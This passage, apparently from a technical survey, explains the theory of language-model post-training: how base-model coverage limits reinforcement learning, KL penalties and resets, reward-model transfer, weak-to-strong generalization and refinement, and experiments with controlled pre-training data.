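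Foster and colleagues also prove that changing the training loss cannot achieve the same result. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm that explores only with policies from the class can both use few labels and run in polynomial time, even if its running time is allowed to grow polynomially with e^(1/β). This rules out a fast version of XPO for these models. SpannerSampling avoids the limit because its reweighted policies lie outside the class.

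Exploring from partial responses can greatly reduce the amount of sampling needed. If the best policy makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as the base model does, the coefficient for the whole response is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, while the largest ratio for any single token is 2. A second algorithm returns to partial responses and explores from there, working backwards from the last token to the first. The amount of sampling it needs grows polynomially with the token-level ratio. The rewards still apply only to complete responses, so the reduction comes from exploring step by step, not from extra feedback. The algorithm requires the best policy to have a simple form at every token, which a simple reward on complete responses does not guarantee. The amount of sampling also depends much more heavily on the other parameters, and Foster and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

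### The base model barrier

Developers mostly train language models with policy gradient methods, not SpannerSampling. These methods make rewarded responses more likely. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate the resources such methods need for a language model with fixed features. In their setup, each prompt has a single correct response of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. Their margin assumption is that some setting of the weights, scaled to length 1, gives the correct next token a score at least γ higher than any other token whenever all previous tokens are correct. A larger γ makes the task easier.

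If the base model gives the correct response to a prompt with probability at least α, a variant of policy gradient reaches an error of ε on such prompts with about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm first tries the current model's own response. If that is wrong, it samples from an equal mixture of the base model and uniform random guessing until it finds the correct response or reaches a limit. The margin assumption means that about 1/γ² corrections are enough, as in classical results on linear classifiers, and each correction takes about 1/α draws. With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.001, that makes 100 corrections of 1,000 draws each, or 100,000 queries. For ε = 5%, the second term adds only 2,000. With α = 10⁻⁹, the total is 100 billion.

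Different prompts have different values of α, so the cost of a low overall error depends on the hardest prompts that the learner cannot afford to fail. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure this by the likelihood quantile Q(ε), the largest α such that at most a share ε of prompts have a base probability below it. It contains the same information as the coverage profile, read in the other direction. Suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of 0.2 on 90% of prompts, 0.001 on 8% and 10⁻⁹ on 2%. With γ = 0.1, the formula gives these costs:

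| Target error | Likelihood quantile | Reward queries |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 | about 1,200 |
| 5% | 0.001 | about 100,000 |
| 1% | 10⁻⁹ | about 100 billion |

Uniform guessing among k tokens at each of N positions finds a particular response with probability k^(−N), so 1/α never needs to exceed k^N. This bound helps little, because k^N is about 10¹⁹³ with 32 possible tokens and 128 positions.

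For some tasks, every learner that trains on outcome rewards with access to the base model needs about 1/(Q(ε)γ²) queries, so a better algorithm cannot reduce this number in the worst case. Better pre-training does not always solve the problem either. If the number of labelled pre-training examples is well below 1/(γ²ε), there are tasks on which every pre-training method leaves a likelihood quantile no better than uniform guessing. With many more examples, ordinary supervised training alone brings the error down to about ε. In these worst cases, reinforcement learning with outcome rewards is either infeasible or unnecessary, which Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the base model barrier.

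The barrier concerns orders of magnitude on the hardest tasks. A developer may care a great deal about a constant factor, such as raising a model's accuracy from 20% to 90%, and according to the theory, outcome rewards do this efficiently where α is reasonably large.

Process rewards reduce the number of tries because the learner no longer has to guess a whole response at once. Suppose a checker indicates after every token whether the response is correct so far. The learner can try tokens at the first position until the checker accepts one, then move to the second. Even with uniform guessing, the search takes on the order of Nk tries instead of k^N. In the example with 32 tokens and 128 positions, Nk is 4,096. With a base model, the inverse of a token-level likelihood quantile replaces k. This quantile depends on the least likely correct token in a response rather than the product of all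 its token probabilities.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested this on an artificial task with 32 tokens and 128 positions. The prompts clustered around 32 centres, and at four of these the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹². Outcome rewards did not improve any of the four, while process rewards raised their average probability. They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 competition maths problems, with 64 attempts at each. The post-trained model had a higher likelihood quantile at the larger error rates, but both models' quantiles were zero at the smallest. This comparison is weaker evidence, because 64 failures in a row show only that the chance of success is probably below about 5%.

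The theory assumes that the step checker is always right, but for a real proof or program, judging whether an unfinished attempt is on course can be as hard as the task itself. Clay and colleagues had to build their step rewards by hand when they extended their experiments to a competition problem, which was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A language model gave partial credit for each of five intermediate results. They conclude that sparse rewards, not reinforcement learning as such, prevent a model from learning behaviour that its base almost never produces. Their rewards required knowing the solution in advance, so the method does not help with problems that nobody has solved.

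### Losing coverage during training

Good coverage at the start does not guarantee fast learning, because policy gradient samples from the current model, not the base model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training can make the best response rarer even while the average reward rises.

For example, a model might give the best response, with reward 1, with probability 0.17 and a good response, with reward 0.9, with probability 0.60. The remaining probability is spread thinly over many responses with reward 0, so the average reward is 0.71. The gradient for each response's score is its probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.17 × 0.29 = 0.049 for the best response and 0.60 × 0.19 = 0.114 for the good one. The good response's score rises so much that, after normalization, the probability of the best response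 falls slightly.

In this example the fall is small and temporary, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case where it is severe. The base model needs at most six draws on average to produce the best response, so best-of-N with 600 draws would miss it at most 1% of the time. Under REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, however, the average number of draws needed becomes exponential in 1/√ε before the policy settles within ε of the best reward. The gradient almost vanishes, and training takes exponentially many steps to recover. The construction uses exact gradients and a separate adjustable score for every response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses causes the fall.

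A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this. The penalty must be of order ε to allow a policy within ε of the best reward, and a penalty that small is too weak to stop the best response from losing probability. The remedy is to use a strong penalty but regularly replace the reference policy with the latest trained one. If each round found its optimum exactly, K rounds with penalty β would produce a policy proportional to π_ref × exp(Kr/β). Ten rounds at β = 1 would therefore give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, and would raise the probability of a correct answer from 0.001 to 0.96. Each of the ten rounds would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e, and the probability of the best response would never fall.

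Real training only approximates each round. For models with fixed features, Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that the base model's coverage governs how many samples and gradient steps several algorithms with such resets need. These algorithms include simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, two widely used policy gradient methods. Resets preserve existing coverage but don't create any. If the base model produces a correct answer with probability 10⁻⁹, training still has to sample one before any round can reinforce it.

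### Transferring imperfect reward models

A developer can also use another reward model to look for good responses. Many already exist for related tasks or other languages, and simple scoring rules can serve the same purpose, but their quality on the new task is usually unknown. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how to use them to reduce the number of human preference labels RLHF needs.

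Each source reward model defines a policy, the base model reweighted by exp(reward/β). The learner wants to collect data with whichever policy best covers π*, the optimum for the true human reward. It cannot measure that coverage directly, but the KL penalty provides a substitute. By the identity derived earlier, a policy's shortfall in J is exactly β × KL(π‖π*), so a policy with a high value must be close to π*. Huang, Li and colleagues turn this into a bound on the average coverage coefficient, the mean of π*(y | x)/π(y | x) over responses from π*:

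coefficient ≤ 1 + κ × (J(π*) − J(π))/β

Here κ is a constant of order e^(2R/β), and rewards range from 0 to R. The bound applies to policies that keep the probability of every response within a factor of e^(R/β) of its probability under the base model, and to mixtures of these policies.

No similar result holds without the penalty. Suppose one response has reward 1 and another has reward 0.99. A policy that always gives the second loses only 0.01 in reward but never produces the first, so its coverage coefficient is infinite. With a positive β, such deterministic policies are far from optimal, and the learner can exclude them before it starts.

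The bound is much weaker when β is small. With R = 1, β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.05, κ is about 9.3 and the coefficient is at most 1.5. With β = 0.1 and the same shortfall, the bound is about 240 million, only half the maximum that the limits on the policies already imply. At penalties this weak, the result supports choosing policies by value as a principle but barely constrains how well a particular policy covers the optimum.

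The algorithm, Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO), spends a fixed share of its rounds on ordinary online learning. In the other rounds, it collects data with whichever policy has the highest estimated value, choosing among the source policies and a policy distilled from all the preference data so far. It estimates the source policies' values optimistically, so that it tries each one enough to evaluate it, and the distilled policy's value cautiously. TPO can therefore use a good source early on and stop using the sources once the distilled policy is better. With W sources, the best of which falls short of the optimal policy by Δ, the early stage lasts about W²/Δ² rounds, or 1,600 for four sources and a shortfall of 0.1, ignoring constants. In the long run, the total shortfall grows as the square root of the number of rounds, at a rate that does not depend on the complexity of the policy class.

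TPO is too expensive to run on a language model, so the researchers tested a simpler version that chooses policies by their win rate against the current model. They trained T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, to summarize news articles, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. The four sources were two automatic measures of similarity to a reference summary, ROUGE and BERTScore, and two larger T5 models. These are the win rates of the transfer method against three alternatives:

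| Training round | Against no transfer | Against using only ROUGE, the worst source | Against using only T5-large, the best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1% | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 54.5% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 53.3% | 50.6% |

The method did about as well as one given the best source in advance, and it switched back to ordinary online learning automatically in the third round. The gains over no transfer were consistent but modest, and they were measured on a very small model with simulated preferences.

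### Showing the answer and searching for it

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the search because its data contain the target response. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number, the score of the correct answer relative to everything else, which determines the probability p of giving that answer. The gradient of the supervised objective, log p, is 1 − p, and the gradient of the expected reward is p(1 − p). If p is 10⁻⁹, the supervised gradient is almost 1 and the reward gradient is about a billionth. A learner that estimates the reward gradient from samples will almost always get exactly zero.

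Korbak and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised training minimizes KL(data‖model), an average over the data, so every response in the data that the model makes too unlikely adds to the loss. Reinforcement learning minimizes KL(model‖π*), an average over the model's own responses, so a response the model never samples does not affect the estimate.

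In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's analysis, reinforcement learning and supervised learning make the same kind of update once the learner has a correct response. The difference is that in reinforcement learning the model has to find each correct response itself, which takes about 1/α draws. Distillation fine-tunes a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, so the teacher's coverage of the task matters more than the student's. If the teacher solves a problem half the time and the student one time in a billion, collecting a correct solution takes two draws on average instead of a billion.

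The formulas 1 − p and p(1 − p) also suggest that the two methods need different examples. The supervised gradient is largest for answers the model almost never gives, while the reward gradient is largest when the model succeeds half the time. This broadly matches practice. The s1 model gained strong mathematical reasoning from fine-tuning on a small set of hard, varied problems, while DeepSeek-R1 relied on large-scale reinforcement learning.

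*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) gives similar advice based on a different analysis. It studies a one-layer transformer that estimates a linear function's weights from input–output pairs, improving the estimate over several steps. The target inputs vary more than the pre-training inputs in certain directions. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model every intermediate estimate, while outcome supervision penalizes only the error of the last one.

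The paper derives the exact solution for supervised fine-tuning. Training replaces what the model computes in the directions that the fine-tuning data contain and leaves the other directions unchanged. The best data therefore lie only in the directions that pre-training covered poorly, where the model performs badly. If the data also vary slightly in directions where the model already performs well, training overwrites good pre-trained values with poor estimates. In simulations with 400 input dimensions, the error first fell as the number of fine-tuning prompts grew, then rose to a peak when that number equalled the number of directions in the data. When the overwriting was severe, even very large datasets left a higher error than the best small one.

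Training with outcome supervision can be unstable. For long prompts, each reasoning step initially multiplies the remaining error in a given direction by −Δ/σ, where σ is the variance of the pre-training inputs in that direction and Δ is the extra variance in the target. If σ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, three steps reduce the error to an eighth. If σ = 0.1 and Δ = 1, three steps make it 1,000 times larger, and training has to use extremely small updates to avoid diverging. The ratio is similar to a density ratio because it compares the target's extra variance with the variance in the source. Outcome supervision therefore works best on tasks that pre-training has partly covered, and it requires a lot of data and many training steps.

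Javanmard and colleagues found the same contrast in a GPT-2-style model with 9.5 million parameters on the same artificial task. More fine-tuning data first reduced the test loss and then increased it, while more data for outcome supervision kept reducing it. The argument for small fine-tuning sets is that new data interferes with what the model already does well, so it is weaker when a developer can keep the two apart. The paper's version of reinforcement learning is also easier than the real one, because it computes the error from the true weights and gets a gradient from every prompt, however bad the model's answer. A language model that earns a reward only for a correct answer must sample until it finds one, in addition to coping with any instability.

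## Alignment as selecting a behaviour the source model contains

A developer who wants a language model to behave in a certain manner, such as politely or in the voice of a pirate, doesn't need it to find one rare response. Many different responses to each prompt would do, and the model may already produce some of them, because its training text contains polite writers and fictional pirates. Latent-concept models make this precise by treating the pre-trained model as a mixture of K components:

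p(y | x) = α₁ p₁(y | x) + … + α_K p_K(y | x)

Each component describes how the model responds under one latent concept, such as a persona or a task. The weights αₖ are nonnegative and sum to 1, and nobody observes which component produced a given response. Alignment then means changing the weights but not the components.

### How examples change the weights

Suppose the prompt contains examples of the desired behaviour. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of each component is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gives to the examples. (The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form.)

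For example, suppose a pirate persona has a weight of 1% and each example is three times as likely under it as under the rest of the mixture. The persona's odds start at 1 to 99. Eight examples multiply them by 3⁸, or 6,561, which brings them to about 66 to 1, a probability of 98.5%.

Even if the persona's starting weight is one in a billion, 19 such examples make it more likely than not, whereas random sampling would take a billion responses on average to produce it once. But a persona with a weight of zero stays at zero, however many examples the prompt contains. The calculation assumes that the model treats the examples as independent and updates exactly by Bayes' rule, which is a strong assumption about a real network.

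### Weak teachers and strong students

The available examples may be flawed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model can learn from a supervisor less capable than itself, as it would have to if people supervised superhuman systems. A small model took the place of the people. The researchers fine-tuned it on correct labels, used it to label new examples and fine-tuned a larger base model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

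(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students beat their teachers in almost every case, a result the researchers called weak-to-strong generalization. The models were GPT-4 and smaller models of the same design. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were similar in size. On predicting the human preferences behind ChatGPT's reward models, recovery was usually about 10%. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%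 for the smallest teacher and largest student.

Burns and colleagues suggested that weak labels elicit abilities the strong model already has. In support of this, larger students repeated their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students. But when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass over the data, as it learned to copy the mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, although finding that point requires correct labels.

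### Why naive fine-tuning falls short

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) models alignment as a transfer problem with latent concepts. The source is the strong model before alignment. Its k-th component predicts βₖ·x plus noise, where x is a list of numbers between −1 and 1 and the weight vectors βₖ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The target is a single component with weights β*. The learner can sample from the source but never sees target outputs, only labels from a weak teacher. The teacher uses the right concept but either adds noise to the correct answer or uses somewhat wrong weights, βʷ.

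One of their examples involves a pirate persona. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model Falcon-7B answered like a pirate but wrongly named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

The central assumption is that the target function lies in the convex hull of the source's components, the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Naive fine-tuning doesn't use this assumption. Somerstep and colleagues model naive fine-tuning as fitting the weak labels with a penalty for moving away from the source's average prediction. With unlimited data, this produces a blend of the teacher and that average.

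Suppose the source has two equally weighted components, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the target is (1, 0, 0). The source's average is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Let the teacher be (0.8, 0, 0.6), which resembles the target but has an error in a third direction that neither component uses. Measured by squared distance from the target, the source's error is 0.50 and the teacher's is 0.40. An equal blend of the source's average and the teacher is (0.65, 0.25, 0.3), with an error of 0.1225 + 0.0625 + 0.09 = 0.275. The best possible blend gives the teacher 57% of the weight and has an error of 0.271. More weak labels only determine the teacher's weights more precisely, so they can't remove this error.

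In general, if γ is the weight on the teacher and α* is the target component's weight in the source, the error is at least

γ² × (teacher's error) + (1 − γ)² × (source's error) + γ(1 − γ)(1 − α*)(1 − β*·βʷ)

This gives 0.25 in the example, slightly below the exact value. The blend still beats both the teacher and the source, so it would count as weak-to-strong generalization for Burns and colleagues. Its only shortfall is that it never reaches the target.

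The hull assumption allows a much better answer. The point closest to the teacher on the line between the two components is (0.9, 0.1, 0), which has an error of 0.02. Moving to the closest point in the hull removes errors that point out of the hull but not errors that point along it, so a teacher at (0.8, 0.2, 0) would stay where it is.

### Relabelling with the strong model

The components of a real language model are hidden, so nobody can project onto its hull. Somerstep and colleagues propose refinement instead. The developer prompts the strong model with several weakly labelled examples and a new question, then keeps the answer as a new label. After repeating this for many questions, the developer fine-tunes the strong model on the new labels. The answers all come from the source model's components, and the examples shift the weights towards the right one. In the film example, GPT-3.5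 answered like a pirate and correctly named Paul Newman.

Flawed examples can select the right component because they only need to fit it better than the others. The teacher at (0.8, 0, 0.6) is at a squared distance of 0.4 from the first component and 2.0 from the second. A teacher closer to the wrong component would select that one, with growing confidence as examples accumulate. With n refined labels, m examples in the prompt, d inputs and noise variance σ², the error is at most of order

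dσ²/n + C × exp(−m(β*·βʷ)²/(36σ²))

where C depends on the components' starting weights. With σ² = 1 and a similarity β*·βʷ of 0.8, about 260 examples shrink the second term by a factor of 100. Halving the similarity quadruples that number.

The researchers tested three tasks, with small models such as Llama 2 7B as teachers and GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini as students. In the persona task, GPT-4o scored content and pirate style from 1 to 10. Naive fine-tuning reduced content scores substantially, and weaker teachers did more damage. The researchers also tried two alternatives based on the methods of Burns and colleagues. Bootstrapping has the teacher train GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. Data doubling, their substitute for the confidence loss, trains on both the teacher's answer and the strong model's own answer to each question. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores on two question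 sets, averaged over four teachers:

| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Data doubling | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Refinement preserved content best, but on AlpacaEval it transferred less of the style than bootstrapping. Results were similar when the strong model had to learn to explain science through analogies. Style scores improved when the strong model first summarized the teacher's style in a sentence and answered with that sentence as an instruction.

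The mathematics task used teachers that had been fine-tuned on correct solutions. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on the teachers' answers never improved it on GSM8K or MATH, two sets of maths problems, and often made it much worse, but training it on refined answers improved it. GPT-4o-mini did better when trained on refined answers than when trained directly, but little better than it did without fine-tuning.

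These results look less favourable to weak labels than the 2023 experiments, partly because the standard is higher. Somerstep and colleagues count a method as successful only if the student outperforms the same strong model given no weak supervision, whereas Burns and colleagues compared the student with its weak teacher. The students were also chat models that could already answer well, so weak supervision could damage more existing ability than it could in the base models of 2023.

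### What refinement leaves behind

A year later, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, showed that refined labels generally come from the wrong mixture of concepts. In the pirate calculation, eight examples raise the persona's weight to 98.5%, so 1.5% of the new labels come from other personas. Generating more labels doesn't change that share. The earlier theorem avoided this problem by letting the number of examples in each prompt grow without limit.

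The 2025 paper describes an idealized procedure that does reach the target:

1. Fit a mixture to the source data to estimate the strong model's components.
2. Fit another mixture to the teacher's labels to estimate how often each concept occurs in the target.
3. Match each of the teacher's concepts to the most similar source component.
4. Combine the strong model's components with the target's proportions.

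The teacher's mistakes affect only the matching. In the example with three coordinates, the procedure would return (1, 0, 0) exactly, given enough data. The procedure requires that the components be distinguishable and that each of the teacher's concepts be closer to its own counterpart than to any other. It can also need a lot of data. For the mixtures of linear functions used here, the error in the weights falls as n^(−1/8) under the known guarantee, so halving it takes 256 times as much data.

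To test the idea, the researchers sampled responses from GPT-4o-mini, grouped them into clusters and fine-tuned the model on the cluster most similar to the teacher's answers. The model learned the persona and kept its accuracy, whereas naive training had reduced accuracy and refinement had transferred the persona only partly. But the test relied on a source model that already mixed the desired persona with an undesired one. If the persona appeared once in a billion responses, there would be no cluster to find. The researchers also doubt that the procedure is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

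### When training on weak labels is enough

Other theorists have proved that plain training on weak labels can work well. The main difference is whether the student can reproduce the teacher's mistakes. These are the results of training different students on unlimited labels from the teacher at (0.8, 0, 0.6), when the target is (1, 0, 0):

| What the student can learn | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
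| Any weights | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.40 |
| Any weights, with a penalty that gives an equal blend | (0.65, 0.25, 0.3) | 0.275 |
| Any weights on the first two coordinates only | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.04 |
| Only weighted averages of the two components | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.02 |

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general rule for the last two rows. If the student's possible functions form a convex set that contains the target, and training finds the one closest to the teacher, then

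student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between student and teacher. In the last row the misfit is 0.38, and 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.02. The rule follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The closest point in a convex set forms an angle of at least 90 degrees between the teacher and any other point of the set, including the target. A student that can match the teacher exactly has no misfit, and the rule then promises no gain. If the best function in the set has an error of ε, the bound gains an extra term of order √ε. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the rule to classification. They also relaxed the convexity condition by allowing the student to average several models, at the cost of a further error term.

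A student may also be unable to copy its teacher's mistakes without making others. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) consider a teacher that mislabels a text but labels many of its paraphrases correctly. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't reproduce the mistake without getting the paraphrases wrong too. They tested this on film reviews, with a teacher that only checked whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurred more often. A student that merely counted words could have copied this rule exactly. On negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time, while a student with good pre-trained features was wrong at most 4% of the time in any of five runs. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35% in its worst run. The researchers had predicted from their measurements that correction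 was more likely for negative reviews.

Even a student that can copy every mistake may not do so if it has limited data. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024), the teacher's accuracy tends to 50% as the problem grows, while the student's tends to 100% if it has enough weak labels. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has a simpler example of the same effect. The teacher's squared error is 0.4 because its main feature is a noisy version of the correct answer. The student's main feature is the correct answer itself, and it also has many features that are pure noise. It fits the teacher's labels almost perfectly, but it memorizes most of the mistakes through the noise features. These have almost no effect on new inputs, where the student's error is 0.16.

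This protection depends on the amount of data. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the teacher once it has many more weak labels than features. Somerstep and colleagues' lower bound holds with unlimited data and few features, so the theories don't contradict each other.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let the student's features change during training. Their model of reward learning assumes that pre-training has found a subspace of s dimensions that contains the relevant feature, but not the feature itself. Ignoring constants and logarithms, training on a good teacher's outputs then takes about s^1.5 examples, or 1,000 if s is 100, however many dimensions the inputs have. This training also largely preserves the features for other tasks if the network devotes enough neurons to them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on inputs from all directions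 damages the features that resemble the target's. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the student's feature will be more accurate than the teacher's.

### Checking whether the source contains the target

When the hull condition fails, refinement can make the labels worse. Suppose the source and the teacher, (0.8, 0, 0.6), stay the same, but the target is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The teacher's error is now only 0.08, while no mixture of the source's components has an error below 0.72. Refinement would still settle on (1, 0, 0), which has an error of 0.80, so relabelling would replace fairly good labels with bad ones. Because the source and the weak labels are the same as before, the learner can't use them to determine whether refinement will help or harm.

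Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for students that learn linear functions of fixed features. Such a student inherits only the part of a teacher's error that its features can express, as in the third row of the table. They construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data and identical teachers' outputs. In one, the student does worse than the teacher, with a squared error of 4.25 against 3.25. In the other, it does better, with 8.25 against 11.25. No amount of unlabelled data is therefore enough to tell whether training on the weak labels will help or hurt.

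Correct labels can settle the question, and sometimes very few are needed. In the example with three coordinates, a single noise-free label for the input (0, 0, 1) would be enough, because the correct output is 0 if the target is in the hull and 0.8 if it isn't. Li and Cai show that the number of correct labels needed to choose among several teachers depends on the number of unresolved differences between them, not on the size of the student's representation. But people supervising a system that knows more than they do would lack correct labels.

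For a real language model, the condition is hard even to state. A softmax model gives every response some probability, so if each possible response counted as a component, every behaviour would lie in the hull and the condition would rule out nothing. The condition is only meaningful for a limited set of components, and nobody knows what those are. A developer can show that a behaviour is within reach by prompting the strong model to produce it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the prompt was poor.

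The persona experiments hardly test the condition, since a few examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 talk like a pirate. Burns and colleagues raise a similar concern, which they call pretraining leakage, about their own results. Their strong models had trained on text that showed people doing tasks like the ones tested, so the right behaviour may have been unusually easy to elicit. Pretraining text may contain no examples of superhuman performance.

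## Experiments in which the pre-training data are known

When a released language model solves a hard problem after reinforcement learning, nobody outside its developer can tell whether similar solutions were already in its pre-training text. Some researchers avoid this uncertainty by creating the training data themselves. If a program generates the data, they know the true probability of every response and can calculate the coverage profile directly. They can also make a skill rarer in the data, keep everything else fixed, and see what later training does.

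Experiments with known pre-training data are less realistic because the models are usually tiny by current standards and the tasks are puzzles that a program can generate and check. A share of the data that is large enough for a small model to learn arithmetic may be too small, or more than enough, for a large model to learn to write software. In several experiments, researchers compromise by starting from a released model with one to eight billion parameters and teaching it invented functions or symbols, so they control only the new material.

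### Coverage and KL divergence in a graph puzzle

Chen and colleagues compared the coverage profile with the KL divergence on a path-finding task. Each prompt lists the edges of a graph whose nodes lie in layers, and the response is a path from the first layer to the last. Each graph has eight middle layers of four nodes each. In six of them, only one node leads any further. In the other two, one even-numbered node and one odd-numbered node lead further, so every graph has four valid paths.

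A hidden rule determines which path appears in the data. In 90% of the fine-tuning graphs, the path takes even nodes in even layers and odd nodes in odd layers. In the other 10%, it does the opposite. A model could in principle work out which rule applies by combining the parities of half the nodes, but this was too hard for the small GPT-2-style transformer in the experiment. The model's pre-training data contained equal shares of both kinds of graph and a third kind with random paths.

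A simplified calculation shows why the coverage profile eventually got worse during fine-tuning while the KL divergence kept falling. Suppose a model knows both rules but can't tell which one a graph follows. It can divide its probability evenly between the two candidate paths or match the 90:10 split in the data:

| Probability on the common and rare rules | KL divergence | Coverage profile at N = 5 | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
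|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 97% |
| 90:10 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 82% | 94% |

Minimizing cross-entropy leads to the second model, which is better for a single attempt but worse for five. In the experiment, coverage was likewise best midway through fine-tuning, when the model did equally well on both kinds of graph. Across checkpoints, the two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but the coverage profile predicted it better for large N. Chen and colleagues' tournament also picked a checkpoint with higher pass@N than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

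A second experiment varied the path length, using 8, 16 or 24 middle layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. In 5%, half the middle layers offered a choice that depended on the parity of every usable node in the graph, a rule the model didn't learn in the available training. The remaining 1% had 16 valid paths, and the data contained one chosen at random. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, but the coverage profile did not depend on length.

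This would be expected if the model guesses on the hard graphs. Each guess between two nodes contributes log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the hard graphs add about 0.14 nats to the KL divergence with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24. They can add at most 0.05 to the coverage profile because they make up 5% of the data.

Chen and colleagues built both tasks to produce these effects, so the experiments confirm that the mechanisms work in a trained transformer but don't show how common those mechanisms are. If 40% of the graphs had followed a rule the model couldn't learn, the coverage profile could have been poor too.

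### How rare a demonstration can be

In the graph task, the model could still produce the right path in a few attempts. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when only a small part of the training data demonstrates a method that works. Their main task is to multiply 50 numbers, each 1 or −1. Some training examples give only the final product, while others are long demonstrations that give the running product after each number. A transformer learns the long form quickly because each step multiplies just two numbers, but learning to give the product immediately would take an impractical amount of data.

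The researchers trained four-layer transformers from scratch on about 13 million examples. A model that always chose its most likely next token did no better than random guessing when fewer than a third of the examples were long, and was always right when more than a third were.

The threshold comes from the second token, where a response either stops after the first number or continues. Let p be the share of long demonstrations, all of which continue. Short responses stop, and half of them begin with the same token as a long one, so they make up a share of (1 − p)/2. Continuing is therefore more likely only if p > (1 − p)/2, or p > 1/3. At p = 0.25, the model has a 60% chance of stopping at that point, so it always stops when it takes the most likely token. But random sampling still produces a long, correct response 25% of the time.

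Reinforcement learning that rewarded the correct final product raised accuracy at p = 0.25 from random guessing to 100%. It used a tiny fraction as many sequences as pre-training. The model's typical response grew from one token to 50. Starting reinforcement learning too early could fail, even though responses still became longer.

The theory covers a simpler method, which repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own correct responses. Long responses are always right and short ones are right half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long response. If 25% of responses are long at the start, their share passes the threshold after one round. If 1% are long, it takes six rounds, and if one in a million are, it takes 19.

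The main difficulty is therefore sampling the first long response, rather than the number of rounds. If long demonstrations made up one part in 2⁵⁰ of the data, 49 rounds would still be enough in principle, but the model would need about 10¹⁵ samples on average to produce that first response. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the two-stage method remains efficient if the share of long demonstrations falls no faster than a fixed inverse power of the number of inputs. With 50 inputs, for example, the share could be 1/50², or one in 2,500. The proof uses a simplified linear model and a reward that checks every step. In their experiments, the method also worked with a reward for the final answer alone.

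They found the same pattern on less artificial tasks. A small transformer that multiplied five-digit numbers went from almost 0% to 100% accuracy when 25% of its training examples showed the working. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included the reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on full solutions, and then higher. By the end, its solutions looked different from those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers think it was drawing on its original pre-training, which they did not control.

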